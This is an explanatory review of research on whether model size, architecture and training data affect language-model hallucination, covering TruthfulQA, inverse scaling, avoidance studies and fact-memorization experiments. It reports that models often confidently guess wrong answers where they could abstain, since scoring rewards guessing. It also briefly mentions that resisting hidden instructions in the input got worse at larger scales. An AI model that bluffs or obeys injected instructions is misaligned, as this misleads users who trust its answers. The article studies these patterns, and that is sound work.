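# Do larger language models hallucinate less? The evidence on size, architecture and training data

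## What hallucination rates measure and what model size means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is plausible but false, or when the document the user supplied doesn't support it. Language models range in size from about a hundred million learned numbers to well over a trillion, and the larger ones usually score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The published evidence on whether they also hallucinate less is mixed, partly because studies divide the number of false answers by different totals and often compare models that differ in much more than size.

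### Language models and their parameters

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's parameters are the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities from the text so far. They include the weights, which set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

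The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer refines the model by giving it further examples, rewarding desirable answers and penalising undesirable ones. Post-training strongly affects how readily a chatbot abstains, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know.

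Next-token prediction trains a model on text without labelling statements as true or false. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can lead to hallucinations. A model can learn spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, but a model that has not stored a particular birthday can still produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that a pre-trained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, a bound that does not depend on parameter count. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least roughly a fifth of birthdays. The result assumes that the model is well calibrated, which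 here means roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, and it applies before post-training, which can teach a model to abstain.

A model's size can mean its total parameters or its active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. In an ordinary ("dense") model, the two are the same. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small example, has about 7 billion total parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token. Active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes, while total parameters seem to matter more for a model's factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on up to 1,400 increasingly obscure factual questions. Across 41 mixture-of-experts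 models, the total count accounted for 67% of the variance in accuracy and the active count for 41%.

### Factuality and faithfulness

A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that names Charles Lindbergh as the first person to walk on the moon. A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the supplied text does not support. Cossio's example is a summary which has the US Food and Drug Administration rejecting the first Ebola vaccine, when the article to be summarized reports that the agency approved it in 2019. The two can come apart: a summary that adds a correct fact missing from the article is unfaithful and true. (Many papers speak instead of "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text, and "extrinsic" ones, which bring in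 something from outside it. The two vocabularies overlap without matching.)

Very large models can still produce factual hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint of the 2026 work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, all wrong.

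The distinction matters for size because a model must have stored a fact to answer from memory, but mostly needs to read the text to answer from a document. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) reports hallucination rates for the same models under both conditions, with 2,318 answers in each. Gemma-4-26B, a Google model, hallucinated in 85.4% of its answers without supporting evidence and in 13.3% with it. For the much smaller OLMoE-1B-7B, the rate fell from 99.7% to 66.2%. Each model's size was the same in both conditions, so a hallucination rate depends on the task as well as the model. Pooling the conditions gives Gemma a rate of 49.4%, which is far from its rate in either one.

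### Four ways to count

A grader can sort replies to factual questions into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a fraction of some total, but studies use different denominators.

The simplest denominator for a hallucination rate is the total number of questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, uses it to compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Of all the questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and o4-mini 75%. Their accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was nearly equal at 22% and 24%. The error rates differed because gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on only 1%.

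Dividing the number of false answers by the number of attempted answers excludes abstentions, so the result is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one. A reader who sees only the answers might care most about this rate, but it does not measure how many questions the model declined to answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 professional and academic topics, divide by the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Their graders also recognize a partly correct answer, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8, so their formula is

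hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (partly correct + wrong + abstained).

This rate counts the questions a model either answers wrongly or declines to answer, and gives the share that it answers wrongly. It measures behavior more than knowledge, so a model that knows very little can score well by abstaining.

The last option is to count tokens instead of answers, and *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* includes token-level detection results. The hallucination rate then depends on the length of the answer. A 200-token biography with a four-token wrong date has a rate of 2% if a study counts tokens, but 100% if it counts answers.

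Some studies avoid the choice by counting every incorrect response as a hallucination. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), which covers models of up to 72 billion parameters, does this for short questions by checking whether the response contains one of the accepted answers. A reply of "I don't know" contains none of them, so it also counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate then equals one minus accuracy, and a model that answers more questions correctly hallucinates less by definition. This convention is legitimate for studying what happens inside a model when it errs, but it cannot show whether larger models are better at declining to answer.

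### One set of answers, opposite rankings

A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how much a hallucination rate depends on its denominator. The small model answers few questions correctly and often abstains, while the large one answers far more correctly and rarely abstains.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Abstained | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 45% |
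| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 50% | 47% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 90% |

The large model hallucinates more than twice as often as the small one when the rate is measured over all questions, and 3.6 times as often when it is measured over questions not answered correctly. Its rate over attempted answers is very slightly lower, but with so few answers, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. If every reply without the right answer counts as a hallucination, the large model's rate is much lower, at 50% against 80%. The rate per token can't be calculated because the counts do not include the length of the answers. An author could therefore use this table to argue that size reduces hallucination, or that it increases it, without making an arithmetical mistake.

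Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. The small model then scores 20 − 20L and the large one 50 − 45L. The large model scores higher when L is below 1.2, because its extra right answers outweigh its extra errors. At a penalty of 3, which might suit a setting where people act on the answers without checking, the small model scores −40 and the large one −85.

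### Knowledge and behavior as separate factors

Two of these rates have a simple connection, and it explains most of the confusion. Leaving partly correct answers aside:

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × (rate of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly)

For the small model this is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, and for the large one 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. The first factor reflects how much the model does not know, and the second reflects how often it gives a wrong answer when it does not know. Size may affect either factor, and the effects can pull in opposite directions. If the large model had given wrong answers to only 25% of the questions it could not answer correctly, as the small one did, its errors would have been 12.5% of all questions. At 40%, its errors would have matched the small model's 20%, so its actual rate of 90% more than cancelled the benefit of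 its better knowledge.

The separation is imperfect because a lucky guess counts as knowledge, and an abstention on a question that the model could have answered counts as ignorance. The 50 questions that the large model missed are also probably harder, on the whole, than the 80 that the small one missed, so their rates of 90% and 25% describe behavior on different sets of questions. Still, with the identity we can ask whether the larger models in any reported result knew more, abstained less, or both.

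Larger models should hallucinate less because more parameters can store more facts, leaving fewer questions that a model might get wrong. But storing more facts does not make a model abstain when it lacks one, and developers who select models by accuracy favor guessing at any size, because a guess may earn credit and an abstention never does. OpenAI suggests that small models may sometimes recognize their limits more easily, because a model that has learned no Māori can say so, while one that has learned a little must estimate how reliable its answer is.

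### Why released models are not an experiment on size

When given evidence, OLMoE-1B-7B hallucinated in 66.2% of answers and Gemma-4-26B in 13.3%. Gemma has more parameters, but the two models also come from different developers and differ in training data, design and post-training. Each of these differences is a confound, something that varies along with size and could explain the result instead. An experiment on size would hold them all fixed and change only the number of parameters.

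Comparisons within a model family, a set of models of several sizes that one developer releases under one name, come closer to this, but the developer may train each size differently. A common example is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Comparisons across release dates have a further problem. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A newer, larger model may therefore hallucinate less for reasons other than its size.

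Outsiders cannot compare many of the most widely used models by size, because the developers do not publish parameter counts. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates lower bounds on size from how much well-known text a model has memorized. Li uses factual recall instead. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and Li uses this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy. The estimates are imprecise. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimates also cannot be used to test whether size predicts knowledge, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

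Two of Li's choices make the fit between size and accuracy on the open models look somewhat stronger than it is. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because accuracy on them did not rise steadily with size across a series of reference models, and excluded models with pathologically high refusal rates. But the relation does not depend entirely on these choices. On SimpleQA, which Li did not design, size accounted for 90% of the variance in accuracy among the ten open-weight models with published scores.

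Abstention can distort even this fairly robust link. Li's method put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 892 billion parameters, Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li does not conclude that the models shrank. The later versions refuse far more often, and the scoring gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so more refusals lower the measured knowledge and therefore the estimated size.

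## Early studies in which larger models gave more false answers

The claim that larger language models are less truthful goes back to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested models on questions that invite popular misconceptions and found that the largest were generally the least truthful. A 2024 paper in *Nature* found that newer and larger models gave wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer. People still cite both studies as evidence that size increases hallucination, although the models tested are now obsolete and, in both studies, much of the small models' apparent advantage came from replies that did not answer the question.

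### The TruthfulQA test

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Examples include "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" (the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens) and "Who really caused 9/11?" Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by testing drafts on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and discarding the ones it consistently got right. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

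TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. The standard is literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false. Irrelevant true statements count as truthful, and so do "No comment" and "I don't know", so a model could score 100% by declining every question. For this reason, the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it was potentially relevant and reduced uncertainty about the question. They graded the answers themselves, and an outside checker disagreed with their reference answers on 7 of 100 sampled questions.

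The study covered 14 models in four families. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J, an open variant of GPT-3 with different training text, were trained only to predict text. UnifiedQA has a different architecture and was further trained to answer questions. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family. The first two columns of percentages are shares of all questions, and the last is calculated from the published figures.

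| Model | Parameters | Truthful | True and informative | False, as a share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 80% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 81% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% | 81% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% | 80% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 35.4% | 12.4% | 82% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 20.8% | 77% |
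| UnifiedQA | 60 million | 58.0% | 8.0% | 84% |
| UnifiedQA | 2.8 billion | 54.0% | 19.1% | 70% |

In GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was about 17 percentage points less truthful than the smallest. The gap was 6 points in GPT-2 and 4 in UnifiedQA, though a 4-point gap on 817 questions could be chance. GPT-3 became less truthful with each increase in size, but in GPT-Neo/J the 2.7-billion-parameter model was slightly more truthful than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. A person with internet access answered a sample of 250 questions and was truthful on 94% of them.

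### Imitating human errors

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might answer falsely. The first is that it has not learned a task well enough. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer errors of this kind. The second is that people often repeat a false belief in writing, which makes the false answer a likely continuation of the question. A model that predicts human text better should then give that answer more often. They call such an answer an "imitative falsehood" and use the term "inverse scaling" for performance that gets worse as models grow.

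GPT-3's answers about what happens if you smash a mirror fit this account. The smallest model's answer was "You smash a mirror." The 6.7-billion-parameter model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The larger models' false answers may have come from odd phrasing that the largest GPT-3 in particular handled badly, since more than half of the questions in TruthfulQA were selected because that model got them wrong. To test this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia or common sense. If the phrasing had caused the errors, large models should have done badly on these controls too, but truthfulness on the controls rose with size in all four model families. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to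 the scores, and GPT-Neo/J showed a similar decline to GPT-3 even though the questions had not been filtered against it. TruthfulQA acknowledged that these checks are better at ruling out quirks of wording than weaknesses to do with meaning.

However, the filtering exaggerated the result for GPT-3. On the 380 unfiltered questions, its average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.32 and 0.26 for the next two sizes, then rose to 0.28 for the largest. The largest model was still less truthful than the smallest, but it was no longer the least truthful of the four. The small rise from 0.26 to 0.28 could be due to chance.

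### What the small models did instead

In all four families in the table, the largest model gave more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. It scored lower on truthfulness because it gave far fewer answers that were true but uninformative, which made up 22.8% of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers and 2.2% of the largest one's.

If uninformative true answers count as abstentions, the change in GPT-3 with size can be separated into knowledge and behavior. The share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, which reflects its knowledge, fell slightly from 85.8% to 81.8%. The share of those failures in which it gave a false answer, which reflects its behavior, rose from 73% to 97%. As a result, false answers rose from 63% of all questions to about 80%. Nearly all of the change in behavior came from the disappearance of irrelevant replies such as "You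 smash a mirror." Such replies don't indicate caution, but this measure gives a small model that produces them the same credit as a model that declines to answer because it doesn't know.

Among informative answers, the share that were false hardly changed with model size in GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J and fell as models got larger in the other two families, so the small models had no clear advantage on these answers.

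The imitation theory still has some support from a multiple-choice version of the test, in which a model cannot avoid the question. The authors computed the probability each model assigned to the true and false reference answers, then scored the model by the share that went to the true ones. Larger models did worse here as well. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J scored 12% lower than the 125-million-parameter one, so it put relatively more weight on the false answers. But no model significantly outperformed random guessing, and most fell below it. The result is good evidence that, over this range of sizes, better text prediction alone did not make models favor true answers over popular misconceptions, but it is weaker evidence about how often a model would state falsehoods in ordinary use.

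The prompt had a larger effect than model size. When the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, its share of truthful answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%. The share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so the prompt mostly made its answers more noncommittal.

### How later training changed the trend

Newer models soon departed from this pattern. An appendix to the TruthfulQA paper reports that multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes for Anthropic's models, OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 post-trained on human preferences, while Gopher's developers had filtered its pre-training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources.

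The Anthropic result is the most useful because it includes a comparison. The company used a post-training technique called context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without it, Anthropic's model showed the same decline in truthfulness with size as the original GPT-3. Context distillation therefore reversed the trend, so the decline was not a fixed property of large models.

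The recovery was so slow that, if the InstructGPT trend continued in a straight line, a model would need 10²⁰ parameters to reach 48%, compared with 95% for a person. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress, and cautioned that three data points per family were too few for strong conclusions about the trend.

TruthfulQA is also less useful for testing today's models. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on them. A higher score could partly reflect learned corrections to the test's 817 misconceptions rather than a general gain in truthfulness. The same problem has affected other tests. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes DeepSeek models and GPT-4o doing much worse on programming problems published after their release or after their training data ended. It adds that developers who filter training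 text for overlap with a test can still miss paraphrases of its questions.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) looked for tasks beyond TruthfulQA on which larger models do worse, through a public contest with a top prize of $100,000. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none won a higher prize. The organizers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that the results were not specific to one family of models. They measured scale by training computation, which reflects the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters.

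Only one of the winning tasks fitted Lin and colleagues' explanation that models imitate bad patterns in the training text. In that task, the model was given "if P then Q" and "Q is false" and had to conclude that P is false, an inference that people often get wrong too.

Four of the winning tasks bear more on faithfulness than on factuality. In one, the model must write a sentence that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must answer a question that depends on the new value. Larger models tended to rely more on what they had memorized and less on the prompt. A model that does this could misreport a document whose contents conflict with its training data.

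The contest cannot show how common inverse scaling is, because the judges rewarded entrants for finding it. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, performance fell with scale and then recovered once models were large enough. When the prompt included one worked example, the performance curve for every task became U-shaped or flat.

Another of the winning tasks, which inserts the word "not" into quiz questions, could produce such a curve. A small model that answers at random would score at chance. A somewhat larger one might correctly answer the original question, as if the "not" were absent, and so score below chance. A still larger model might take the "not" into account and answer correctly. A study that tested only the first two sizes would show inverse scaling but not the recovery.

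Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on a contest task about resisting instructions hidden in the input. So a trend among small models, whether rising or falling, may not hold for larger ones, and the largest model in TruthfulQA's original four families had 175 billion parameters.

Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in the amount of computation a model uses to answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which cites TruthfulQA as a precedent, presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. This effect is separate from that of parameter count, but the two are easy to confuse when a new model is larger and also reasons for longer.

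### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks and, unlike TruthfulQA's headline score, counted non-answers separately from correct answers. It tested 32 models: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks were addition, anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, multiple-choice science questions, and jobs such as reformatting a list or rewriting a schedule. With 15 wordings of each task, the models produced about 4.2 million responses.

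Simple automatic rules sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant category was much broader than abstention, because it included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that nobody could read as an answer.

As models grew and received more post-training, they gave more correct answers and fewer avoidant responses, but no fewer incorrect answers. In GPT-4, avoidant responses almost vanished. Wrong answers therefore made up a sharply growing share of the responses that were not correct, a measure nearly the same as the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. The paper calls this ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

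Older models, however, did not consistently avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, as they should have if avoidance reflected an awareness of their limits. Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty from people's expectations and found that avoidance correlated with it only weakly, and only in a few combinations of model and task. Errors became more common as questions got harder, but avoidance mostly did not keep pace. The models also still failed on some very easy questions, so users could not find a level of difficulty at which errors were unlikely.

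The change still matters to users because a plausible error is harder to catch than a useless reply. In a separate survey, people judged whether model outputs were correct and often accepted wrong ones. They came close to reliably catching errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

The study provides more limited evidence on factual hallucination than its title suggests. The city questions and some of the science questions depend on stored facts, but wrong sums and badly reformatted lists are errors of calculation and editing. An average over the five tasks therefore combines these errors with hallucination in the usual sense.

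### Size or post-training

The paper's title names both causes, "larger" and "more instructable", but comparing the GPT models alone cannot separate their effects. For example, avoidance fell drastically between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, but text-davinci-003 has 500 times as many parameters and, unlike ada, also had post-training with human feedback. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.

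Nine pairs of models, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA-2, allow a better test because the models in each pair have the same parameter count and pre-training, but only one received post-training. Across the study's scaling analysis, the post-trained models gave avoidant responses much less often than the raw ones and wrong answers much more often. Size cannot explain a difference between two models of the same size, so post-training accounts for a large part of the result.

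Incorrect answers also became considerably more common with scale among the raw models, which had no post-training, so post-training does not explain the whole increase. Zhou and colleagues plot this trend against training computation, which mixes the effects of parameters and data, since the LLaMA models had learned from roughly three to six times as much text as the BLOOM models. Within the GPT-3 and BLOOM families, however, nearly all of the extra computation came from extra parameters. All four raw GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, and the six raw BLOOM models on 350 to 366 billion, so size probably did contribute to the increase in incorrect answers.

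The effect of size is less clear. The raw models' avoidant responses tended not to be answers in any sense, because a raw model continues whatever text it receives and might follow one question with another. As such models grow, they get better at producing an answer where one should come next, and this alone can turn an unusable response into a wrong one. The same thing seems to have happened in TruthfulQA, where the smallest GPT-3 repeated part of the question and the largest gave a definite, false answer. In both cases, the larger model did not lose any ability to admit ignorance that the smaller one had.

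Post-training taught that ability to some extent. In the post-trained models, explicit statements that the model did not know replaced some of the unusable text, but the pattern was inconsistent and too weak to offset the general fall in avoidance. The authors suggest that developers caused the fall by rewarding high scores and diligent-looking replies and penalizing answers that hedged. If so, different incentives should produce different behavior, which would fit the wide gap in abstention between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini.

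Zhou and colleagues also excluded models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and warned that these might behave differently. Most leading systems now use both, so the study's rates are a poor guide to current models, though its division of responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant remains more useful.

### How long such findings last

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, examined how quickly published claims about language models go out of date. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and estimated how much of it remained at the end of that period. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect was left. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown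 stronger.

The high rate of invented references is one of the early findings that no longer hold. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they found that fabricated citations were rare, though some models still produced them. Hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names for software packages had become less common but still occurred. This fits the view that models now handle common cases well but still struggle with obscure ones.

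The study compares models by release date, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from size. A finding counts as expired based on the trend across all 20 models, so it may still be true of some individual models.

The number of fabricated citations in print may not fall even if each model fabricates fewer. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. That total depends not only on how often each model invents references but also on how many researchers write with AI, which models they use and whether they check the references. Many of the 2025 papers would also have relied on older models than those that now do well in the Stanford test.

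## Models of different sizes trained on the same facts

To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train the models themselves. For *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models of five sizes from scratch on the same lists of facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. On those facts, the larger models hallucinated less. This is probably the cleanest evidence that size reduces hallucination, but it covers only failures to recall something the training text stated.

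### From a graph of facts to training text

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triplet of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. Hron and colleagues took triplets from Google's Knowledge Graph, wrote each one out as a short string with a special marker before each part, and trained the models to predict the next token as usual. The models did not have to learn grammar or recognize one fact in many wordings. Each triplet appeared once in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

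The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The full dataset held about 558 million triplets, and the main results come from samples of 10% and 1%, or about 65 million and 6.5 million. Training lasted up to 20 epochs on the larger sample and up to 200 on the smaller. The researchers also held back 19,311 triplets from every model. They kept all the facts about a subject together, because a model trained on someone's date of birth could otherwise work out that person's held-back age.

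In the test, each model received a subject and a predicate and supplied the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair. The models always answered, so the rates below are the same whether calculated over all questions or only over attempted answers.

### Results on seen and unseen facts

On a fixed dataset, larger models and models trained for longer generally hallucinated less about facts they had seen in training. After the longest training on the 1% sample, the largest model still hallucinated in about 5% of its answers at temperature 1, where a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token, the rate fell to about 1.5%. But many questions had several right answers, such as the tracks on an album, and the model produced fewer of them at low temperature.

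Reaching these low rates took a lot of computation. Models needed at least 20 epochs to get close to the lowest rate for their size, while developers usually train on ordinary text for one or a few. To reach a rate of 5% or less, a model also had to be about ten times larger than the "compute-optimal" size, which gives the best text prediction for a given amount of computation. Hron and colleagues took their estimate of that size from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022).

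At the same size and number of epochs, models trained on the 10% sample, which had more distinct facts, hallucinated more about their training facts than models trained on the 1% sample. More text usually improves a language model because sentences share patterns, but learning one album's track list does little to help a model learn another's. So a larger model trained on more facts may recall them no better than a smaller model trained on fewer.

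On the held-back facts, no model's hallucination rate fell below 50%. The models could infer some of the missing objects, but making a model larger does not let it infer a date of birth that was never in the training data. Long training eventually raised the hallucination rate on unseen facts while lowering it on seen ones, and this trade-off was sharper at temperature 0.

### Detecting the errors that remain

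Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag the models' hallucinations. They made the best detectors by copying the model under test and retraining all of the copy's parameters to classify answers as hallucinated or not. These detectors scored worse on larger models, using a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged answers that were hallucinations) with recall (the share of hallucinations that the detector flagged).

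Part of this result is arithmetic, because a detector's precision falls as hallucinations become rarer. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers. If half of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, it flags 400 of them along with 50 correct answers, so its precision is 89%. If only 5% are hallucinations, it flags 40 of them and 95 correct answers, and its precision drops to 30%. The detector is equally good at telling true from false in both cases. The paper wrongly describes its score as independent of the hallucination rate, although it acknowledges elsewhere that the imbalance between hallucinations and correct answers strongly affected the detectors. The result therefore doesn't establish that a large model's errors look more like the truth. Users still face a problem, because when errors are rare, most warnings may be false alarms.

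### How many facts fit in a model

The simplest explanation for the benefit of size is that larger models can store more facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew the details at random, so a model could not guess them from general patterns, and calculated how many bits of information it must have stored to reach its accuracy. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

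A worked example shows what this means. A birth date in these biographies has 67,200 possible values, so recording one takes log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. The birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits, and recording which names are in use adds two or three more. At 50 bits a person, a model with a billion parameters could store about

(1 billion × 2 bits) ÷ 50 bits = 40 million people

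after 1,000 exposures to each fact, or 20 million after 100. The numerical precision of the parameters matters too. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

In the knowledge-graph experiment, the smallest model had about half a parameter for each triplet in the 1% sample, and the largest had about 250. At 1 or 2 bits per parameter, the smallest could store at most about one bit per triplet, far too little for a date of birth, while the largest could store hundreds of bits. Lack of space can explain why the small models failed, but it probably doesn't explain the largest model's remaining errors. Most of those disappeared at temperature 0, so they came from choosing tokens at random.

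Later studies found different numbers of bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, measured how much further they could compress the strings by using each model, and found a capacity of about 3.6. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for models that memorized random labels. These studies measured different things, since a model can make a string easier to compress without being able to answer a question about it. In all three, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to parameter count, so the linear relationship is better established than the number of bits per parameter.

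Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that, with enough exposures to the facts and no wasted capacity, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) gave a much less optimistic estimate, that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, would take a trillion parameters and 100 epochs. It also found that models memorize frequent facts more readily and that later facts can overwrite earlier ones, which makes rare facts especially hard to keep.

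### Why more facts can mean more errors

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, worked out what happens when a fixed memory has to hold more facts. Suppose there are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers, and a model sees the answers to M of them. If it can store B bits in total, its error rate over all N questions is at least

(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

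Here δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate on the seen facts when each gets B/M bits of memory. The second term covers the unseen facts, on which the model can only guess. The table gives the paper's results for 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits of memory.

| Facts seen | Lowest error on seen facts | Lowest error on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
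| 2,000 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the model sees more facts, it gets worse at recalling each one but slightly better over all the questions. Hron and colleagues also found worse recall of seen facts when they enlarged the dataset. With 1,000 facts, raising memory from 640 to 2,560 bits cuts the lowest error on seen facts from 53.1% to 9.6%. The calculation spreads memory evenly over the seen facts, but a model that stored some of them well and ignored the rest would not have to get worse as the list grew.

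Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by teaching them made-up facts through a small set of added parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, errors on the taught facts rose as the number of facts grew, and adding more parameters delayed the rise. Errors on facts the models had never seen stayed near 90%, which is chance with ten possible answers. The added parameters are only a rough stand-in for memory, so the result supports the general pattern but not the exact curve.

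### Rare facts need larger models

Ordinary training text repeats some facts thousands of times and others hardly at all. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000, it was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model.

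People who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts don't make questions harder in themselves. To test the effect of frequency directly, Kandpal and colleagues removed the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. Both versions of the model did badly on questions that had had few. The frequency of a fact in the training data therefore affects recall, and developers can change that frequency without changing the model's size, as experiments on the training-data mix do.

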